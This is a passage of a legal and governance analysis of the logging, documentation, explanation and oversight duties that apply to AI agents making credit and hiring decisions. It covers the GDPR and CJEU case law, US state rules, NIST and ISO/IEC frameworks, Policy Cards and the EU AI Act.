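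An agent's actions are easier to document than its reasons. A broker must keep a memorandum of each customer order, with its terms, the times of receipt and entry, and the identity of the person who entered or accepted it. The duty still applies when an agent places the order, but the firm is left unsure whom to name as that person. FINRA's supervision rule similarly requires evidence of who reviewed an employee's message, which message it was, when it was reviewed, and what the firm did about it. If an agent reviews 500 messages and passes three to a compliance officer, the firm also needs evidence for the 497 that no person reviewed.

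Reasonable firms differ on which intermediate steps to keep. Keeping every model call protects a firm against a later finding that it should have kept one, but it also accumulates personal data and material that opponents could use in litigation. A defensible policy would be to keep each step the firm would cite to prove compliance, and to put that policy in writing before an examiner asks.

### What the GDPR requires

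European law addresses the reasons for automated decisions through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), binding since May 2018, puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the credit agent, the controller is the lender. Six of the GDPR's provisions matter most.

| Article | Duty | Effect on the credit agent |
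|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Be able to demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles, such as accuracy and using no more data than necessary | The lender needs evidence of which data the agent used |
| 13 and 14 | Inform people about the processing, whether the data come from them or from elsewhere | The notice must cover both the application form and the bureau report |
| 15 | On request, give a person their data and information about the processing, normally within a month | The rejected applicant can ask about the logic of the decision |
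| 22 | Take no solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | The refusal needs an exception and safeguards |
| 30 | Keep a register of processing activities, with purposes, types of data, recipients and, where possible, retention periods | One entry can cover all loan decisions |
| 35 | Assess the impact before high-risk processing starts | The lender must do this before launch, and again if the risk changes |

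Where a decision falls under Article 22, Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The quoted phrase has caused much of the litigation.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender that could easily have an employee decide may not be able to rely on the contract exception. Article 22 would still apply if an employee approved every refusal without reading it. The authorities expect the reviewer to have the competence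 and power to change the outcome.

No article of the GDPR requires an agent trace. The Article 30 register resembles technical documentation because it describes the processing in general and would be the same whether the agent handled one application or a million. The practical reason to keep logs comes from Article 5(2), which puts the burden of proof on the lender. An applicant who alleges that the agent used someone else's bureau report does not have to prove it, and a lender without records of the run will struggle to disprove it. Fines for breaching Articles 5, 13 to 15 and 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the limits for Articles 30 and 35 are half that.

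### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how these articles apply to automated credit checks. In the first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), a German lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held and asked it to delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

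After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The Court applied the three conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody contested that SCHUFA's processing was automated profiling. On the third condition, the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

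The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the duties attached to Article 22, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court therefore held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a third party "draws strongly" on when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It left the German court to examine whether German law validly authorised such scoring.

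In a process that uses agents, a decision can occur at an earlier step than the letter announcing it. If the credit agent refused nearly everyone with a low bureau score, the bureau as well as the lender would be making an automated decision. The same could apply to an outside company whose fraud-checking agent supplied a verdict that lenders almost never overrode. To find out whether a lender drew strongly on a score or verdict, an investigator would need records from many runs, since a single trace cannot show how often the lender's agent departed from it.

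The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), concerned a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The operator turned down a customer, CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information about the logic behind the check, as Article 15(1)(h) required. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the Vienna authorities refused, on the view that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

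The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. It based this on the purpose of the right, since a person who doesn't understand a decision cannot effectively contest it under Article 22. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

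Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. The Court held that a company making such a claim must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that the GDPR precludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access where it would endanger a business secret.

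A lender that answered the applicant with a printout of the agent trace would therefore not have explained its decision adequately, because a list of 40 model and tool calls is the kind of step-by-step description that the Court rejected. The lender would still need the trace to write a good answer. For example, it might want to tell the applicant that €200 more monthly income would have led to approval. It could check this on a static model by changing one input and running the model again, but rerunning the agent would also require the saved documents, instructions and model version. The lender should repeat the agent's run several times in case the result varied. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for high-risk systems.

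Some of these GDPR articles may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would remove most of the lender's current doubt. The safeguards would stay. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, and would create EU-wide lists of processing that does or does not need an impact assessment. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. A separate proposal from May 2025 would require organisations with fewer than 750 employees to keep the Article 30 register only for high-risk processing.

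### California and Colorado

Two US states have extended such duties beyond credit. California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

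The Californian rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise it must give notice beforehand and usually let people opt out, although it can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead. On request, it must explain the logic, the outcome and how it used the output. It may leave trade secrets out of the explanation without first showing them to an authority, unlike under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

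These rules matter less for ordinary consumer loans than the list of decisions suggests, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That exemption covers most of the information in a loan application. The rules would apply much more clearly to an agent that screened job applicants.

Colorado passed a broad AI act in May 2024, due to start in February 2026, and later postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. That act never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

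The replacement for Colorado's AI Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on disclosure and records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Businesses must notify consumers before a consequential decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* also lists rights to correct data and obtain meaningful human review, and a three-year retention period for records.

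Colorado's test is whether the technology "materially influences" the decision, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it applies to decisions made on or after the start date. The test is broader than California's. If an agent ranked 200 job applicants for a manager who then read every file carefully, the agent could fall outside California's rules and still be covered in Colorado. The employer would therefore need a record of both the ranking and the manager's choice.

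## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 onwards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, are general frameworks from 2023. Both call for a lot of documentation, but neither specifies what an agent's log should contain. Colorado's first AI act, which never took effect, would have made them part of the standard for judging a business's risk management.

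### Datasheets and model cards

Standard formats for describing AI began with researchers. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, explaining why its makers created it, what it contains and how they collected it. Soon afterwards, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short documents on a trained model's intended use, test results and known limitations. Some developers now also publish system cards, which cover the risks and safeguards of a whole deployed system.

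In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) classes all of these as largely descriptive because they explain how developers trained or tested a system but don't set rules for how it must behave in a particular job. They are technical documentation, so they don't record what the credit agent did with a particular application.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and organisations of any size or sector can choose how to apply it. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), groups 72 desired outcomes, called subcategories, under four functions.

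The Govern function applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, its inventory of AI systems, and who is responsible for what. Map establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its components and the people it could affect, and leads to an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing before release and regularly during operation. Manage means acting on the results by reducing the most serious risks, responding to incidents and, if necessary, switching the system off. Govern applies throughout the other three, which organisations may carry out in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map.

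Five subcategories show what this means for the credit agent.

| Subject | Subcategory | Outcome | Possible application to the credit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Map 2.2 | Document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output | State that the agent cannot verify income paid in cash |
| Monitoring | Measure 2.4 | Monitor the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components in production | Check the document sub-agent as well as the final refusals |
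| Explanation | Measure 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret the system's output in context | Relate a refusal to the affordability figure and the lender's cut-off |
| Incidents | Manage 4.3 | Tell affected people about errors, and document how the organisation tracks them and recovers | Contact applicants whose bureau reports the agent mixed up |
| Shutdown | Manage 2.4 | Have the means, and assign the responsibility, to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | Name an employee who can stop the agent and pass its work to staff |

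More than half of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories mention documentation in some form, but none mentions logs. Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring, suits agents well because it extends to a system's components, so a lender that monitored only its agent's refusal rate would not fully meet it. However, it is one of three outcomes in its group of 13 that don't call for documentation. A lender could monitor the agent on a live dashboard, keep no records, and still claim to have achieved the outcome.

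Measure 2.9 was clearly written for static models. It calls for an explanation of the model, but a refusal by the credit agent may depend on which bureau report a tool returned. Only the second half of the measure, on interpreting the system's output in context, covers that. Manage 2.4 also needs some adapting. If an employee stops the agent mid-run, the agent may already have queried the bureau without sending a decision, so the lender needs a rule for unfinished applications.

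### Profiles and the pending revision

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, numbered AI 600-1. A profile adapts a framework to a particular technology or setting. According to the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, this one adds actions for 12 risks, including data privacy, information security, confabulation (a model confidently stating falsehoods) and the value chain (components from other companies).

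Two of those risks apply to the credit agent. The sub-agent might invent an income figure, and the software company might rely on another developer's language model that changes without notice. But most of the 12 risks concern the content a model generates, and none is specifically about an agent taking a wrong action through a tool.

The 2023 version of the framework is still current. NIST says it is revising it, and the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, is an obvious candidate for change. None of the three deletions would affect the outcomes in the table. A new edition may use different vocabulary, though, because by November NIST (2026) was using the OCC's term for AI, "super intelligence", in a draft report on attacks on agents.

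NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, adapts the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 rather than the AI Risk Management Framework. National Law Review reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments open until 30 January 2026 and an initial public draft to follow. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The instruction hidden in a payslip fits most naturally under securing AI systems.

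The profile would add AI priorities to existing security programmes without replacing any framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* nevertheless warns that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care. That is plausible once the profile is final, but it would be harder to fault a company for departing from a preliminary draft.

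### A template for models, but not for agents

In July 2026 NIST came closer to offering a documentation form that someone could check. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out templates for describing datasets and models to the public. It is a "zero draft", a proposal that NIST writes, gathers comments on and then hands to the private-sector bodies that develop standards. According to NIST, the comment period ran until 16 September. The draft goes next to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's work on AI, whose members could still change or reject it.

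The draft uses "shall", but only to define conformity for organisations that choose to claim it. Its model template has eight main fields:

- identifying descriptors
- intended use
- usage rights and restrictions
- design
- training
- evaluation
- maintenance and monitoring
- governance

Only the first is required. A document that identified the model precisely and contained nothing else could therefore conform.

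A more detailed default profile recommends describing how the model's owner monitors it, for instance by analysing logs, and including incident reports if the model was already in use. A list of changes since release is optional. Amironesei and Dunietz count a document as conforming even if it omits recommended fields, although anyone running a certification scheme could make those fields compulsory.

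For agents, the draft's scope matters more than its short list of required fields. It covers datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work because "documentation practices at this level are less mature". It defines a model as only the architecture and the numbers that training produced, which excludes even a filter that screens the model's output.

NIST considered including systems in the project before proposing to narrow it, according to its *Extended Outline* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, responded to the outline by asking for clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST kept the narrower scope. Its caution is understandable, because a standard written before there is much practice to draw on can entrench bad habits, but it leaves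 the parts of an agent that act without a documentation template.

For the credit agent, a conforming document could describe the language model in full and omit the bureau query, the sub-agent and everyone's permissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes what an auditor would need to test a lender's claim that the deployed agent is the one it documented. The records of the run must identify the model, the versions of the tool descriptions and the versions of controls such as approval steps, and those versions must match what was in force. The software company could add these details voluntarily, since AI 300-1 permits extra fields.

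### The management system in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can test whether an organisation that adopts it meets its requirements. The standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. It has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a lender already certified to that security standard will recognise most of it.

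Clause 7.5 covers documented information, ISO's term for information that an organisation must keep and control, in any medium. The term includes descriptions of processes and records of results, so the credit agent's technical documentation and its logs can both fall under it. The organisation must keep the documents the standard names, such as its AI policy, and any others it considers necessary for the management system to work. It must also review and approve them, protect them from improper changes, and control access, versions, retention and disposal.

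Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers performance evaluation. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. It must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals, and top management must review the whole management system. Performance can refer to the results of the AI as well as to the management system. For example, a lender that uses an agent to decide loan applications could track how often employees overturn the agent's refusals on appeal. It could also track only how quickly the agent works, but an auditor would have good reason to object if the lender's own risk assessment listed wrongful refusals.

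Annex A then lists 38 controls, three of which bear directly on records and monitoring:

- **A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring:** the organisation defines and documents what the system needs while in operation, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- **A.6.2.7, technical documentation:** it decides which documentation each group needs, such as users, partners and supervisory authorities, and supplies it in a suitable form.
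- **A.6.2.8, event logs:** it decides at which stages of the system's life to keep event logs, which must include the time when the system is in use.

Annex B suggests logging details such as the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. These suggestions suit a static model better than an agent that also makes tool calls and hands work to a sub-agent. A separate document, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging in more detail.

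As under ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation must produce a Statement of Applicability. The organisation may justify leaving out a control on the grounds that its risk assessment shows no need for it or that no outside requirement calls for it. A lender could in theory exclude event logs on either ground, but would struggle to justify this convincingly for a credit agent.

Organisations that use both frameworks can reuse much of the evidence from one for the other. NIST has matched its subcategories to clauses in the final draft of the ISO standard. For example, it links Govern 1.5, on continuing monitoring and periodic review, to the clauses on carrying out risk and impact assessments.

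### What a certificate attests

A certificate means that an independent body audited the management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The auditors look at a sample of the evidence. They don't certify that the credit agent calculates affordability correctly, that its logs are complete, or that the lender complies with the law.

Two certified lenders could therefore keep very different logs. One might store the whole trace of each run, and the other only one line with the date, application number and outcome. Both could satisfy A.6.2.8 if their logs matched their own policies and risk assessments.

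The certificate's scope matters, as it does under ISO/IEC 27001. The software company's certificate might cover how it develops the agent, but not how the lender runs it.

In November 2025 the European standards bodies opened a formal consultation, called an enquiry, on adopting the ISO/IEC text as a European standard. They plan to publish it in January 2028. Adoption would not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

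### The case for a form that can be checked

Several researchers object that the frameworks leave too much unspecified. Mavračić argues that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act all define what information must exist but give it no structure that software can verify, so compliance depends on manual audits and scattered evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's framework as high-level guidance that does not follow the EU's legal duties, and ISO/IEC 42001 as a process standard without procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act.

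Buscemi and colleagues break the AI Act's requirements into specific checks. They classify each check as a control or a test, and by whether it applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. For human oversight, they use ISO/IEC 42001 to support a check that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. To support the check that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions, they instead use an auditing manual from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors.

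Both frameworks are deliberately flexible, however. NIST states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and ISO/IEC avoids specific guidance on management processes so that organisations can combine the standard with methods they already use. A hospital's diagnostic model and a lender's credit agent have too little in common for one log format to be useful for both. Providers also treated FedRAMP's fixed values as ceilings, which is another reason to be cautious about setting fixed requirements.

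This is a good reason not to impose one format on everybody, but a weaker reason to let an organisation choose no format at all. The lender could choose its own fields and still be required to declare them in advance, precisely enough for an auditor to test the logs against them. Neither framework requires a declaration that precise.

### Policy Cards

Policy Cards, which Mavračić of the company Symbiotic Dynamics proposed in October 2025, are one attempt to supply it. A Policy Card is a file, readable by people and software, that sets out what one deployed agent may do, what it must do and what evidence it must leave. Its ten sections cover, among other things, the agent's setting and jurisdiction, its rules of action, monitoring, performance thresholds, and links to the frameworks that each part is meant to satisfy.

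Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect must be to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. A card for the credit agent might include these three rules:

| Subject | Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agent | Query | Credit bureau | The name matches the application, and the agent has made no earlier query for it | Allow |
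| Credit agent | Send refusal | Applicant | The sub-agent has flagged a payslip as forged | Require escalation |
| Document sub-agent | Send letter | Applicant | Always | Deny |

A rule can also list the evidence that each use must produce. For the first rule, that could be the two names and the number of earlier queries. The monitoring section states which events and fields the system logs, how many days the organisation keeps them, and how often someone reviews them. Exceptions need a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. Because every card has a version number, an auditor can see which rules applied on the day of a refusal and what has changed since.

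A separate program, the validator, checks the card itself and rejects it if a section is missing or an effect is unknown. It also compares sections, so it would report an error if the bureau rule required evidence that the monitoring section did not list. Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 makes such an automatic check possible.

Passing the validator shows only that a card is complete and consistent. A card with a one-day log retention period would pass if someone reviewed the logs daily, although Regulation B requires US lenders to keep the information they used for 25 months. The validator also requires at least one link to each framework, but it cannot check whether the linked rule satisfies the clause.

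Mavračić describes the card both as instructions to the agent on what it must and must not do and as something enforcement software can use. Enforcement by software is much safer, because a host program can refuse a forbidden tool call even if the model has misread the card. But the host program can apply only conditions that it can test. It can easily count earlier bureau queries, but it has no comparable way to test whether a refusal letter gives the applicant the true reasons.

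## What the EU AI Act requires, 2021 to 2026

The EU AI Act turns much of what the voluntary frameworks recommend into law. For a high-risk system such as the credit agent, it requires a technical file, automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The software company, as provider, has most of these duties, and the lender, as deployer, has the rest.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

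The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, in a draft that sorted AI systems by risk. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. These models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks, and most agents now run on one. European Sources Online dates the two institutions' informal agreement on the Act to 9 December 2023 and its publication to 12 July 2024.

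The Commission's draft of Article 12 would have required logging capabilities to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the final article does not. The final Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, where the draft set no minimum. The Parliament also added a right to an explanation.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices.

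According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union delayed the duties because starting on time risked an unjustified rise in companies' costs, as standards, specifications and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The shortage of standards was a real problem, although the Act has always let providers comply without them. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standard on logging is late again.

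Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One earlier sale exempts the whole type, so if the software company sold the agent to one lender in November 2027, it could sell the same version to others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

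The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27 but not the later articles on monitoring after sale, serious incidents and explanations. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. The articles that were not postponed probably have little practical effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later.

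### Who bears which duty

| Duty | Article | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the technical documentation | 11 and Annex IV | Provider |
| Make the system able to log events | 12 | Provider |
| Supply instructions for use | 13 | Provider |
| Make human oversight possible, and assign people to it | 14 and 26(2) | Provider for the design, deployer for the people |
| Make the system accurate, robust and secure | 15 | Provider |
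| Keep the documentation for ten years | 18 | Provider |
| Keep logs for at least six months | 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls |
| Monitor the system in use | 26(5) | Deployer |
| Monitor the system after sale | 72 | Provider |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | Provider, with a duty on the deployer to notify |
| Explain decisions to the people affected | 86 | Deployer |

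The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to finish the technical documentation before selling the system, and the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. The amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, the next size up from small and medium-sized companies.

The list of contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV* suits agents better than NIST's draft template because it covers the whole system rather than only the model. The software company would have to describe how the credit agent interacts with outside software such as the bureau's, which pre-trained models and third-party tools the company used, how the parts fit together, and which changes it has planned. It would also have to include signed and dated test reports. Annex IV does not expressly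 require an inventory of the agent's permissions, but the company would find it hard to describe the agent's cybersecurity measures without one.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. This explanation is important for agents because, for example, a lender's staff could not check a refusal using only a list of unlabelled tool calls.

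Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, to a degree that fits its risks, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, avoid trusting the output too readily, override or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The lender must choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. The only fixed rule on approval is for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The credit agent could therefore send its own refusal letters, as long as staff could pause it and reverse a wrong refusal. The lender would still have to follow the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

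Article 15 requires a system to be resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Hiding an instruction for the agent in a payslip fits that description. The article does not mention least privilege, but limiting what the agent can access is an obvious way to limit the damage. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a system that meets that act's relevant conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The 2026 amendment restates this rule in the AI Act without changing it.

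### What Article 12 requires of logs

Article 12, in the text published by the European Commission, requires automatic logging over a system's lifetime and enough traceability of the system's functioning to suit its intended purpose. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes.

| Purpose | Events the credit agent might log |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | The name on each bureau report, and the version of the model that read it |
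| Helping the provider monitor the system after sale | Each payslip the sub-agent flagged as forged, and any later correction |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation | Each affordability figure, and the cut-off the agent compared it with |

The article sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, including credit and recruitment, the provider has to work out the fields from the three purposes.

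A log entry with only the date, application number and outcome might satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, but it would probably not satisfy the AI Act, because it would not reveal that the agent had read the wrong person's report. Article 12 does not mention agent traces either. A provider could in theory log each event separately, but would struggle to show that the agent's functioning was traceable if nobody could connect a bureau query to the refusal that followed.

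Providers should also limit how much they log, since the entries contain personal data. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends logging only what is needed for the three purposes and replacing names with codes where possible. That is sensible for routine entries, but the lender must still be able to link a code to an applicant who complains.

Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later changes to their entries, though it is often said to. Its text does not mention integrity, cryptographic signatures or protection against editing. Buscemi and colleagues base their check for such logs on ISACA's auditing manual.

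A provider does not breach Article 12 merely because its logs lack a cryptographic seal, but there are better arguments for protecting logs. Article 15's rule on outside attacks may cover an attacker who edits the log to hide what happened. A lender that has to prove what its agent did will also be more convincing if its staff could not have secretly changed the logs.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to records with recommendations to use until harmonised standards are ready. The guide is not legally binding, so a provider may choose another method and justify it.

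Article 12 covers the system's ability to log events and does not itself require the lender to leave logging on. That duty comes indirectly from Article 26, which requires the lender to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it generates. The lender could hardly do this with logging disabled.

### Keeping records and monitoring use

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

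The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks too short for credit decisions. A lender that deleted its logs then could face a claim in month nine with a full description of how the agent was supposed to work but no evidence of how it treated the applicant. Because the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, an authority could reasonably expect a lender to keep logs for as long as applicants can normally challenge a refusal.

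The phrase "under their control" is harder to apply to an agent than to a scoring model on the lender's own server. The lender may hold the log of letters, the software company may hold the sub-agent's log, and the developer of the language model may hold the log of model calls. That developer is neither provider nor deployer of the credit agent, so neither retention rule applies to it directly. The software company should either copy the entries it needs into its own log or arrange access to them by contract.

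Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. If they comply with those governance rules, they also count as meeting the main monitoring duty in Article 26(5). Both provisions cover banks, but whether they cover a consumer lender that is not a bank depends on which governance rules apply to it.

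Under Article 26(5), other deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the lender has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. For example, if staff noticed that the agent refused almost everyone whose payslips were in a foreign language, the lender could not just record the problem and wait for the next software update.

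The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 27 requires the lender to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, a duty that few other private deployers have. Since the amendment, the lender can refer to the relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment instead of repeating the analysis.

Providers must also carry out post-market monitoring under Article 72. They must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This may be the article's most useful requirement for agents, because two systems that each work properly alone can still produce a fault when they interact.

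Much of the data will come from deployers, but Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant", so the software company should specify in its contracts what data it will receive. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to set a template for the plan in binding rules. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start for credit agents.

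### Incidents, explanations and fines

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For the credit agent, a breach of such a law is the most likely of these, for instance if it systematically refused applicants of one ethnic origin.

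Article 73 of the AI Act sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

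Fifteen days is a short time if the software company first has to obtain logs from the lender and the model's developer. The company must also investigate without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is easy to break with an agent, because a programmer can rewrite the agent's instructions in minutes and destroy the version that caused the harm. The company should therefore save the current instructions, model version and tool settings before making any fix.

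The Act required the Commission, by 2 August 2025, to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

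The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. If an AI agent refuses someone credit without human involvement, the applicant can already rely on the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Article 86 adds more when an employee makes the decision with the agent's help, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may then not apply. Article 86 would probably not help an applicant if the lender used an older, unchanged agent, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act.

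Breaching any of the articles listed in Article 99(4) can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes Article 26, so a lender that failed to keep its logs could face such a fine. The penalty for refusing an explanation depends on the rules each member state adopts, because Article 86 is not listed.

Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A lender that handed over an edited log could incur this fine even though Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit for each fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage. The amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for fines for prohibited practices.

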